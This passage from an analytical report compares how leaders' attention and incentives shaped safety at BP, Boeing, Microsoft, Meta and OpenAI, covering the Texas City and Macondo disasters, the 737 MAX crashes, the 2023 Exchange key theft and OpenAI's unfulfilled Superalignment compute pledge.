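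In 2004 a ruptured pipe at the refinery caused a $30 million fire, and two other accidents killed three workers. BP's refining leaders nevertheless asked for another 25 per cent budget cut for 2005. The refinery's leader objected and got less than half of the cut reversed. The site's safety plan of 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

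Two days after that warning, the refinery's leader told supervisors that their safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The two statements differed because they rested on different evidence. The leader relied on the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. This rate leaves out deaths, so the three people killed in 2004 did not affect it. In 2003 and 2004 it was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, where it counted for 10 per cent of the total, compared with 50 per cent for cost measures.

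Much of the refinery's safety work followed the same measure. In 2004 staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, under a programme that did not usually examine equipment or managers' decisions. Workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe.

BP had good reason to know that concentrating on injury statistics was dangerous. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins had warned of this in 2000, and BP drew the same lesson from three accidents that year at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Three of its senior engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published that lesson in a 2004 article.

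These engineers had little influence over budgets. Amoco's process safety group had reported to a senior vice-president, but BP broke up the central safety organisation after the merger and spread its work among the business units. Baker and colleagues concluded that this left "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not affect strategy. Information about accidents also failed to reach senior executives. In its report to the chief executive for 2004, BP's refining and marketing division praised "real advancements" in safety but did not mention the three major accidents at Texas City.

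#### Bonuses or blindness

The best evidence for the incentive account comes from a change in the bonus scheme. The Texas City refinery tracked the share of process safety tasks, such as recommendations from hazard reviews, that staff had completed. Managers dropped this measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and the completion rate fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The refinery still calculated the rate and had a target of 90 per cent, but without the bonus this was apparently not enough to keep the rate up. The process safety manager linked the decline to the change in bonuses. But the accidents of 2004 may also have created more tasks and left staff with less time to do them.

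The consultants also found that managers could put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come "later, on someone else's watch". The company as a whole had more to lose, since the explosion cost over $1.5 billion. Even without counting the lives lost, the $235 million of spending recommended by the 2002 study would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of such a loss by 16 percentage points. However, most of that money was for tanks, docks and utilities, and might not have prevented this accident.

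Incentives are less useful for explaining why executives misread the warnings. BP's head of safety for refining told investigators that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City, but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. If that is true, a different figure might have changed their decision. The explanation is also convenient after an accident, because it makes the executives look mistaken rather than stingy.

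The regulator, OSHA, made a similar mistake even though it had no profits to protect. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that the Chemical Safety Board found OSHA had concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates and so paid less attention to process safety. This suggests that the injury rate misled even people whose bonuses did not depend on it. At BP, pressure to save money accounts for most of the cuts, and the injury rate helps explain why years of warnings did not persuade executives to reverse them.

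Benchmarking made the problem worse. BP compared its refineries with competitors using data from Solomon Associates, which had no specific measure of process safety. In 2004 Texas City ranked near the bottom nationally for the time its equipment was available to run, but it spent more on maintenance than similar refineries. Much of the recent increase had gone on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, as the capability trap would predict. Managers responded to the spending gap by adopting a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 per cent.

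### The visit to the Deepwater Horizon

Baker's panel also criticised BP's chief executive, Lord Browne. It thought BP might have avoided many of its failings if he had led on operational safety as he had on the environment (Foley, 2007, *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses*). His successor, Tony Hayward, took over in 2007 and promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations.

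BP introduced a new safety management system, but an expert later testified that it covered only one of the seven rigs BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico, the one it owned. BP leased the other six, including the Deepwater Horizon, which belonged to Transocean. A promise by BP's chief executive therefore had to pass through both BP and Transocean before it affected the people drilling the well.

On 20 April 2010, two senior managers from BP and two from Transocean flew by helicopter to the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew were finishing an exploratory well called Macondo. They arrived about seven hours before the blowout. *Management Walks Arounds* (Hopkins, 2011) described the visit as a "management visibility tour". The rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work, and the managers had come partly to congratulate the crew.

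The tour reached the drill floor while the crew were testing whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. Pressure had built up where there should have been none, and the crew were arguing about why. Daun Winslow, one of the Transocean managers, noticed they were having difficulty and suggested that two of the rig's senior staff stay behind to help. The visitors then moved on. Later he asked the rig's manager how the test had gone and got a thumbs-up. The visitors did not ask what the readings had been or how the crew had explained them.

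The four executives paid more attention to ordinary workplace hazards than to the risk of a blowout. In *Management walk-arounds*, Hopkins argues that visiting executives too often take safety to mean "slips, trips and falls", and that these four made this mistake despite their good intentions. Visitors can see a slippery stair, but they have to ask about the pressure in a well. Hopkins also points out that some companies write a yearly number of site visits into their senior managers' performance agreements. A manager can meet that requirement without discussing the risk of a blowout.

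Oil and gas were already flowing up the well from several kilometres below the seabed when the rig exploded just before ten that night. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) records 11 deaths and 17 injuries. Oil escaped for 87 days, and Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* puts the cost of claims, settlements and cleanup at more than $42 billion.

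Incentives do not easily explain how the managers acted during the visit. All four were still on the rig when it exploded, so they had a personal reason to find out whether the well was safe, and no bonus for finishing early could have outweighed it. They were there during the test and knew enough about drilling to question it, but they did not see its results as a sign of danger. In Ocasio's 2011 terms, they had brought the wrong attentional perspective with them.

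The visiting executives may also have kept quiet out of courtesy, because questions from executives in the middle of a difficult test can distract a crew or undermine the people in charge. A better question might not have saved the rig anyway. The crew had convinced themselves that the pressure was harmless, and might have convinced the visitors too.

Incentives have more to do with the choices BP's engineers made before the managers arrived. The well was weeks late and far over budget. That morning BP had sent home contractors who had flown out to evaluate the cement, because its engineers thought the job had gone well enough to skip the evaluation. Cancelling it saved time and money, but the engineers may also have sincerely believed the cement was sound.

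### The 737 MAX

Commercial pressure affected the design of Boeing's 737 MAX from the beginning. In 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling short-haul jet. Boeing could develop a new aircraft, which might take ten years, or put larger engines on its existing 737 in about six. It chose to put new engines on the 737.

The fullest public account of what Boeing's directors discussed comes from a shareholders' lawsuit. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, drew on the shareholders' complaint and the company's documents. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and so had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true. They alleged that before approving the aircraft in August 2011, the directors asked about the choice of engines, the schedule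 and the penalties in customers' contracts, but not about how larger engines might affect safety.

#### The software and the training limit

The larger engines had to sit differently on the wings, which made the aircraft's nose tend to rise. Boeing's engineers tried to correct this by changing the aircraft's shape, and when that failed they wrote software called MCAS. It moved part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. If that sensor was wrong, the software could push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally, and do it again each time the pilots corrected it.

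Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX after a course on a tablet computer, without time in a flight simulator. Simulator training would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines and less competitive with the A320neo. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, a major customer, a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

This limit on training affected how managers handled concerns about MCAS. In 2013 engineers proposed a feature to detect false sensor readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra training. In 2015 another engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could cause trouble. The next year Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Its analysts calculated that a malfunction could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed pilots would respond within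 four.

In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot texted a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. He still urged America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the FAA did. Pilots at American airlines received manuals with no substantive description of the software. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

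The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reached a similar view of these years. The committee's majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. According to AirInsight (2020), the committee found that Boeing had inadequately addressed or dismissed its employees' concerns about MCAS. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure first among the report's five main factors.

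These decisions mostly support the incentive account. In 2013 the managers gave the engineers' proposal for the extra safeguard at least some attention, but turned it down because of cost and training. In 2018 an engineer at the MAX factory told a manager that he had seen military operations shut down over lesser safety problems. The manager replied, "The military isn't a profit making organization."

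#### What reached the board

None of these concerns reached the directors. Boeing had a Safety Review Board for problems with its aircraft, but it worked below the most senior officers and had no link to the board of directors. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The directors did hear presentations on workplace safety, including a programme called "Go4Zero".

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, first wrote to the board about the crash a week later, and his message did not mention MCAS. The directors held their first call about it on 23 November, and attendance was optional. The schedule for their two-day meeting in December allowed five minutes for eight "watch items", including the disruption to MAX deliveries, and five for a legal memo that included the crash. In February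 the directors decided to delay their own investigation until the regulators had finished theirs.

Soon after the first crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal accident about once every two or three years unless its software was changed. That rate implies an 11 to 17 per cent chance of another crash within four and a half months. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about four and a half months after the first crash, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. No minutes or agendas from between the two crashes mention any discussion of grounding the aircraft.

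Three days after the second crash, Muilenburg added safety figures to his monthly report to the directors for the first time. They covered lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses. BP had taken reassurance from the same kind of figures before Texas City.

Inattention explains the board's conduct better than that of the engineers' managers. Boeing eventually agreed to a criminal settlement of $2.5 billion, and the grounding of the MAX cost its shareholders billions more, so even a director who cared only about the share price had a strong reason to ask in November 2018 whether the aircraft was safe. The directors' inattention was partly the work of Muilenburg, the chief executive, because they depended on him for information and he blamed Lion Air's crew and maintenance. He had deliveries to protect, and when the FAA required changes to the flight manual, he had warned a colleague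 not to let them become something that "restricts near-term deliveries".

Under Delaware law, directors must try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring the company's most important risks, and must not knowingly ignore clear warnings from it. Judge Zurn ruled that the shareholders could pursue claims against the directors on both grounds. Weil (2021), a law firm's commentary, notes that she was willing to infer that if the company's documents did not show the board discussing a matter, no evidence of such a discussion existed. The directors replied in their *Motion for Clarification* that the court had only a partial record. A trial might have resolved this, but the two sides settled two months after the ruling.

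### What changed at Boeing

The board had begun to change before the ruling. In April 2019 it spent about two and a quarter hours on the MAX, and in August it created a permanent aerospace safety committee. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and required at least three directors to have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Zurn (2026) found in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the directors had since discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

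On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 15,000 feet. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Boeing's workers had opened the plug at the factory to repair some rivets and had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody working on it that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. The workers made no record of removing the bolts, so no inspector knew to check them.

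Boeing had told its directors that it was hiring inexperienced workers, that its main supplier of fuselages was sending defective parts, and that employees sometimes certified work incorrectly. According to a 2023 report, efforts to improve this certification had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But the shareholders could not show that anyone had told the directors about missing records of removed parts, the failure most directly connected with the blowout.

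The amount of information may itself have been a problem. The shareholders cited 95 pages of reports that they considered warnings, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed their case, agreeing with the directors that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". But she was deciding whether the directors had acted in bad faith, which is much harder to prove than poor oversight, so her ruling does not establish that the new system was good at finding dangerous faults.

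The board responded to the blowout far more quickly than to the Lion Air crash. In 2018 the directors waited 25 days before holding a call, and attendance was optional. After the blowout, the safety committee met within a day, and some of its members were due to join a factory inspection within two weeks. The new committee probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the events also differed. The door plug came off over the United States, the regulator grounded 171 aircraft within hours, and there was no foreign airline to blame.

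Of these cases, Boeing's reforms come closest to testing whether attention from the top improves safety. Directors spent far more time on safety while the company still had airlines waiting for aircraft and production targets to meet, and serious manufacturing faults persisted. This is evidence against the idea that a board can make a factory safe by discussing safety regularly. The reforms may still have prevented accidents, but nobody can count how many. The board also considered safety when it approved production rates. Managers told it about problems with staff and suppliers, and sometimes postponed an increase because of them.

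The FAA then changed Boeing's incentives. On 24 January 2024 it limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and allowed increases only if quality improved. The next day Boeing paused work at the MAX factory to work on quality, and it later did the same on all its commercial production lines. It also agreed to buy the supplier of the defective fuselages. The cap gave managers who wanted more deliveries a reason to fix the factory first, which three years of reports to the board had not done. But the FAA imposed it less than three weeks after the blowout, when the accident had already drawn attention to safety, so the timing alone cannot show whether the cap or that attention led Boeing to act.

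## Software companies: security at Microsoft and user harm at Meta

Boeing could not easily change the 737 MAX once airlines were flying it. Software companies may change a product every week, so their leaders choose between safety and new features far more often. The harm from a bad choice falls mostly on customers and users, so staff injury rates don't measure it. Microsoft's leaders told their staff in 2002, and again in 2024, that security comes before everything else.

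### Gates's memo and the Windows halt

In December 2001 Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman and chief software architect. Howard gave Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a book he had co-written, and the following Monday Gates emailed to say he had read it and loved it. A few days later Craig Mundie, a senior executive, shared his idea that the company should concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Howard gave this account in a Microsoft retrospective (2022).

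On 15 January 2002 Gates wrote to every full-time Microsoft employee. The memo, printed in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), made "Trustworthy Computing" the highest priority for all the company's work. Staff who had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem were to "choose security". Gates noted that he sent a memo on Microsoft's top priority every few years, with earlier ones covering the internet and the .NET software platform. Employees therefore already knew these memos and had seen the company change direction after them.

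Microsoft then made time for the work. According to an interview with DevX, about four people trained all 8,500 Windows contributors in the last week of January, repeatedly filling a 950-seat room. From 1 February the contributors stopped their normal work to look for security flaws, so they did not have to fit security reviews around feature deadlines. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that the halt was meant to last a month and took nearly two. It accounted for most of the $100 million that Microsoft spent on the effort in six months. The company could afford this, since it earned over $1.5 billion in a single quarter that year, but the halt also delayed products.

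Gates's reasons were commercial. He argued that great features would not matter unless customers trusted the software, and he mentioned the highly publicised viruses of the previous year. The memo could fairly be attributed to market pressure, as the incentive account holds. But Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, and thought it more likely to succeed than the others partly because it came from the top executive. Customers had put much the same pressure on the company during the first two, and neither had stopped work on Windows. Gates's personal involvement probably explains why the third did, although the pressure had also had longer to build.

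### The development rules

Microsoft could not halt work on Windows every year, so its security staff turned the emergency work into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. Senior leaders approved making it mandatory in 2004, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. The rules covered almost any program that handled personal data, connected to the internet or was used by an organisation. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) gives games for very young children as an example of exempt software.

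Under the rules, a central security team assigns an adviser to each product at the start. The product's designers list what an attacker might want and how they could get it, a step called threat modelling. Programmers then run tools that scan the code for common mistakes, and testers feed the program malformed data to see whether it fails. Two to six months before the product is finished, the central team does a Final Security Review.

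In that review, the reviewers re-examined every bug first reported as a security problem and later reclassified as harmless, in case the new label was as hasty as "flaky test" in the office agent example. A product team under deadline pressure could not decide alone whether a worrying fault was a security problem. The review also gave the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would resist attack, rather than a simple pass or fail.

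Microsoft's early figures compare Windows 2000, which its engineers built without the rules, with Windows Server 2003, which they built with most of them. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61 per cent. In an interview published by Microsoft, Howard said critical or important vulnerabilities fell by 63 per cent over the first year. A post by a Microsoft employee reports that critical or important bulletins in each product's first 320 days fell from 40 to 9, a drop of 78 per cent.

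All three comparisons come from Microsoft, and they count the flaws that people found and reported, not all the flaws that existed. Windows Server 2003 also shipped with more of its functions switched off, which made it safer without improving the code. Lipner and Howard called it premature to draw firm conclusions. Within days of Gates's memo, the security specialist Bruce Schneier pointed out in Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to judge than performance or a list of features. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) offers some outside support, reporting that America's National Security Agency believed the rules had improved the security of operating systems.

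The rules stayed in force after the excitement of 2002 faded. Lipner (2019), in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, credited this largely to a central team that helped developers write secure code instead of policing them, and to developers who accepted that the work mattered. Government buyers also began to require the process in their contracts, according to Route Fifty, so Microsoft would have lost sales by dropping it. By then product managers had to follow the rules whether or not executives were paying attention to security.

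### The 2014 reorganisation

In September 2014 Microsoft cut an unspecified number of jobs in its Trustworthy Computing group, as part of 18,000 layoffs across the company. It also put the security and privacy teams in separate business groups. Lemos (2014), in *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*, reported that some security experts feared the company was putting less emphasis on security.

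Scott Charney, who led the group, denied this and said he had designed the changes himself. In a post for Microsoft (2014), he said the group would move into the cloud services division but remain responsible for the development rules across the company. Microsoft had built its security processes for boxed products that shipped every three years, and he thought they were no longer sufficient for online services that changed constantly. Charney had an obvious interest in defending his own plan, but Microsoft did continue to fund security. A year later the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was spending over $1 billion annually on security research and development, according to Fortune (2015).

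The reorganisation let security staff see the cloud business more closely. It also placed the group that had advocated for security across the company inside one of the divisions it was supposed to check. BP had gone further by breaking up its central safety organisation, but the two changes carried a similar risk.

### The key that nobody replaced

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, made up of government officials and industry specialists, investigated major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security.

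The hackers had stolen a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to mark a login as genuine. Anyone who holds such a key can forge logins. Microsoft had created this one in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage in 2021 that Microsoft linked to this manual process. The company had automated the work for business accounts but not yet for consumer ones, and the responsible teams received no alerts about the age of keys. A separate flaw in the software that checked logins allowed the consumer key to open business and government email as well.

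The decision to stop replacing keys makes sense from inside the company. Customers notice an outage within minutes and complain, but an old key works as well as a new one until someone steals it. Gates's memo did not help, because he had asked for services that were both always available and secure without saying which should take priority when the two conflicted. Microsoft dealt with the goal that had just failed and left the other for later, a pattern Cyert and March described.

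Staff at the State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, through an alert they had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Nine months later, the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realised that it had no evidence for part of it. It did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the review board had repeatedly asked about it.

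The review board called the breach preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It quoted Gates's memo and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It recommended that the chief executive and directors focus on security culture directly, and that they consider giving new features lower priority until security had substantially improved.

#### Did attention decay?

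The best evidence that Microsoft's leaders had let security slip is how its competitors handled the same risk. According to the review board, the other major cloud providers had all worked to protect their login systems against this kind of theft after attacks in 2009 and 2011. Google reworked its system so that it could check a login against a record of the logins it had issued, and it automated the replacement of keys where it could. These companies sold similar services in the same market, so competition alone does not explain why Microsoft lagged. But their incentives differed somewhat, because Google had been a victim of the 2009 attack and an agency that already runs on Microsoft's software can't easily switch.

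But a general loss of interest doesn't fit the spending of 2015 or the survival of the development rules. A better explanation is that the rules drew attention to security only when a team designed or released a product. A key that stayed in service didn't come due for a Final Security Review, where reviewers might have asked about its age. Charney had foreseen this gap in 2014, and Microsoft had a second programme for the security of running services, so the company can't claim that nobody had thought of it. The explanation is also incomplete, because the flaw that let a consumer key open government email came from a change to software, which the rules were supposed to catch.

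The review board inferred that Microsoft had a poor security culture from a series of bad decisions, and it already knew their outcome when it judged them. Records of how often Microsoft's executives discussed the security of the login system between 2014 and 2023 would be better evidence, but they are not public.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the review board had finished its work, and expanded it afterwards. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Nadella told employees in May 2024 to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority. This could mean delaying new features or ending support for old systems. Gates had given almost the same instruction 22 years earlier, but Nadella added that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with security.

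Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the staff time at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. A later Microsoft press release (2026) gives 35,000 engineers. By the same arithmetic, the Windows halt of 2002 took about 1,400 years of work. The comparison favours the newer programme, because an "equivalent" number of engineers can include many people who spend part of their week on security while their other work continues. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* makes this objection bluntly, noting that the company did not halt development of its main products as it had in 2002.

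#### What the pay rules reward

Nadella asked for a smaller bonus after the attacks (Pringle, 2024). The board cut his cash incentive from $10.66 million to $5.2 million, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's 2024 Pay Reaches $79M, Up 63% YOY*. His total pay still rose by more than 60 per cent, to $79 million.

The following year directors rewrote the measures behind the cash incentive to stress the security programme. According to Fintool, a financial data site, 70 per cent of the chief executive's cash incentive depended on financial results and 30 per cent on operational ones. The operational part covered security, culture, and a category for products, customers and other stakeholders. Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement shows that shares made up 83 per cent of Nadella's target pay and depended on results in cloud services, consumer services and Xbox games.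 Salary and the cash incentive made up the other 17 per cent, so all the operational results combined could account for no more than about 5 per cent of his target pay, and security for only part of that.

Directors rated Nadella's operational performance at about 152 per cent of target that year. In 2026 his pay fell to $90.6 million because of weaker Xbox revenue, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). His pay alone would still give him much more reason to think about cloud sales than about old keys. The security measure may have more effect by making directors discuss security every year when they set his bonus.

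#### Progress by July 2026

Microsoft's fourth progress report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), came out 32 months after the programme began. It lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The accompanying post, *Securing our future* (2026), adds that logins designed to resist phishing protect 99.97 per cent of the company's combinations of users and devices. More than 99 per cent of full-time employees had completed mandatory training. Microsoft also has deputy security chiefs who answer for security risks, and one central register of those risks.

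These are mostly leading indicators, which measure how well safeguards are working before anything goes wrong. They are much more useful than waiting for the next theft, and a register of every key's age would have exposed the 2021 problem. But Microsoft chose the measures and reports its own results. A percentage of completed work is also little help in judging risks the company left off its list, such as consumer keys, which in 2021 were not on any list that triggered an alert.

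### Proposals and growth measures at Meta

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models, the people working on harm to users had less trouble reaching the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and American regulators. Some of the documents show how a proposal reached Zuckerberg.

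In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a measure called meaningful social interactions. It gave each post points for the responses it was likely to get, with a comment worth many times more than a like. Part of the formula favoured posts likely to be reshared through long chains of users. Facebook's researchers found that these posts were disproportionately false or divisive. In early 2020 the company removed this boost for posts about politics and health, and less false material spread.

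That April Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed further changes to Zuckerberg, including an end to the boost for other subjects. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported that she told colleagues in a note after the meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

Facebook could test a change on a sample of users and learn its effect on MSI within weeks, but it had no equally accepted measure of how angry public debate was. MSI therefore worked as what Ocasio calls a rule of the game, since anyone who proposed a way to reduce harm had to show that it would not reduce interaction, while nobody had to show that more interaction was harmless.

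A second proposal was to hire between 45 and 84 people to work on users' well-being, including bullying and compulsive use. Nick Clegg, then in charge of the company's global affairs, wrote to Zuckerberg in support of it in August 2021. An aide later explained that the plan did not go ahead because of other pressures and priorities, according to emails that two US senators released in January 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal put the cost of the larger version at about $50 million, which is about 0.5% of Meta's $9.2 billion profit in the third quarter of 2021.

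A brief from school districts and other plaintiffs, made public in November 2025, describes a similar choice about teenagers' accounts on Instagram. It alleges that several teams at Meta recommended in 2019 making these accounts private by default, which would have made it harder for strangers to contact teenagers. Meta asked its growth team to study the effect, and the team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million active teenage users a year. Instagram made new accounts private for users under 16 in July 2021 and began extending the protection to all teenagers in September 2024. The plaintiffs selected their evidence to win a case, and a full record might show other reasons for the delay.

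#### Meta's reply

Meta rejects the charge that it puts growth ahead of safety. In September 2021 it said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. By January 2024 Zuckerberg put the total spending at more than $20 billion. The company has called the lawsuits' quotations selective and points to changes such as its protected accounts for teenagers. Zuckerberg also argued that the 2018 ranking change itself showed Facebook was willing to give up growth, because the company knew it would lead people to spend less time on the site.

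That last argument deserves some weight, since a company that cared only about time spent would not have made the change. But the spending figures don't resolve the issue raised in the internal documents, because a company can spend billions on finding bad posts and still reject an inexpensive change to the system that spreads them. The 40,000 included about 15,000 people who review content, and the more posts they remove, the more the company can report. Stepanov's proposal and the one about private accounts would have changed the product itself and reduced interaction or growth.

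### The two companies compared

| | Microsoft, 2001–02 | Microsoft, 2021 | Meta, 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the issue | A security specialist and a senior executive | No alert existed to raise it | Teams working on user harm, and later Clegg |
| Channel | A two-hour meeting, then a memo to all staff | None for the age of consumer keys | Briefings, emails and growth studies |
| Weighed against | New features and release dates | The risk of another outage | MSI, teenage users and other hiring |
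| What brought attention back | Viruses in 2001 | The State Department's discovery and the review board's report | Leaked documents and lawsuits |

The attention-based view explains Microsoft's failure to retire an old key well. The review board's account does not describe anyone deliberately trading the security of government email for profit, and an automatic alert would have cost very little. The view explains Meta less well, because Zuckerberg heard about the boost for reshared posts, understood what his staff were proposing, and set a condition that protected MSI. More reports about harm would probably not have changed his answer unless they had also changed his view of what a launch must achieve.

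Pressure from shareholders can't fully account for that answer either, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and other shareholders cannot remove him. Unlike most chief executives, he could have accepted lower growth and kept his job. But his fortune depends on the share price, and he may have believed that more interaction was good for people.

The companies also differ in who pays them. The victims of Microsoft's breach included government departments that buy its services and can write security into their contracts. Meta earns its money from advertisers, so a teenager who gets unwanted messages from a stranger reduces Meta's revenue only by leaving. If the incentive account is right, Microsoft should respond faster to outside criticism, and it did begin its security programme within months of the breach. But the same government departments were already customers in 2021,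 when Microsoft stopped replacing the keys, and it did not resume the work until after the theft.

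## AI developers: what the theory predicts and what happened at OpenAI

Unlike most software executives, OpenAI's leaders have long said that their product could be catastrophic. In May 2023 Sam Altman signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If executives' stated beliefs were enough to secure resources for safety, OpenAI's safety teams should have had little trouble getting money and computing power.

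### Five predictions

Five predictions about AI developers follow from Ocasio's theory, although he did not write about such firms. The incentive account yields its own prediction on each subject. The last column of the table gives a result that would count against the attention-based view.

| Subject | Attention-based view | Incentive account | Evidence against the attention-based view |
|---|---|---|---|
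| Reporting lines | Safety teams get more people and compute when their head has a standing place in the chief executive's meetings, whatever leaders say they believe | Budgets follow competition and liability, and a new reporting line changes little | Safety's share of compute holds steady after its head loses that place |
| Present and future risks | Leaders first fund work on faults in current products, which customers report every day, though an alarming test can bring a future risk forward | The order is the same because product faults cost money now, and a test matters only if it reveals a threat to revenue | Leaders pay for years of work on a risk that no customer, test or accident has brought to their notice |
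| Rival launches | Testing gets shorter after any launch that dominates the news | Testing gets shorter only if the launch threatens sales or investment | Testing takes as long after prominent launches as at other times |
| Incidents | Safety effort jumps, then fades unless the firm creates new rules, posts or regular reports | Effort lasts as long as another incident looks expensive | Effort stays high for years without such changes, or fades despite them |
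| Merging safety with research | Safety staff join decisions earlier, but less unwelcome news reaches the chief executive | Little changes while the firm faces the same competition and liability | Serious objections reach the chief executive as often as before |

A standing place is a regular slot that a safety leader doesn't have to ask for, such as a weekly meeting with the chief executive. A leader who has one can mention a doubt early, while anyone else must first persuade a colleague that the doubt is worth an executive's time, often with little evidence.

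The accounts overlap most on rival launches, since a launch that fills the news usually threatens sales as well. They also overlap on mergers, because a warning that would delay a model has to pass through a head of research who has promised models by certain dates and so has a reason to play it down. The incentive account could also explain that effect.

One company's history cannot establish whether executives' attention shapes safety priorities. OpenAI changed its leaders, teams and products during three years in which competition also grew, and the order of events does not prove that one caused another. Much of the evidence comes from former employees or the company itself, and both have reasons to favor their own accounts.

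### The 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. No such systems existed yet, so the work was not a response to customer complaints. The company promised this work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a member of its board, led the team with Jan Leike.

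OpenAI's promise counts against the prediction that leaders fund current products first, but the team's later experience supports it. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for processors and that it never received close to the promised 20 per cent.

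Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". If so, they had heard the case for safety more than once and rejected it, so it is hard to say they failed to notice it. Leike's account may be biased, since he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he knew first-hand what his team had asked for and received.

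The way OpenAI distributes compute may help explain how a public promise could fail. According to a later press report, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". A one-time promise does not determine whether executives approve a particular request. They consider each request alongside others for product work, and the harm from refusing a four-year research project won't be visible that month.

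But teams outside safety also lacked resources. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models often had requests denied or got too little compute to test their ideas, and the teams working on video and images felt neglected. A preference for whatever improved ChatGPT would explain all of these refusals, even if executives were not especially inattentive to safety.

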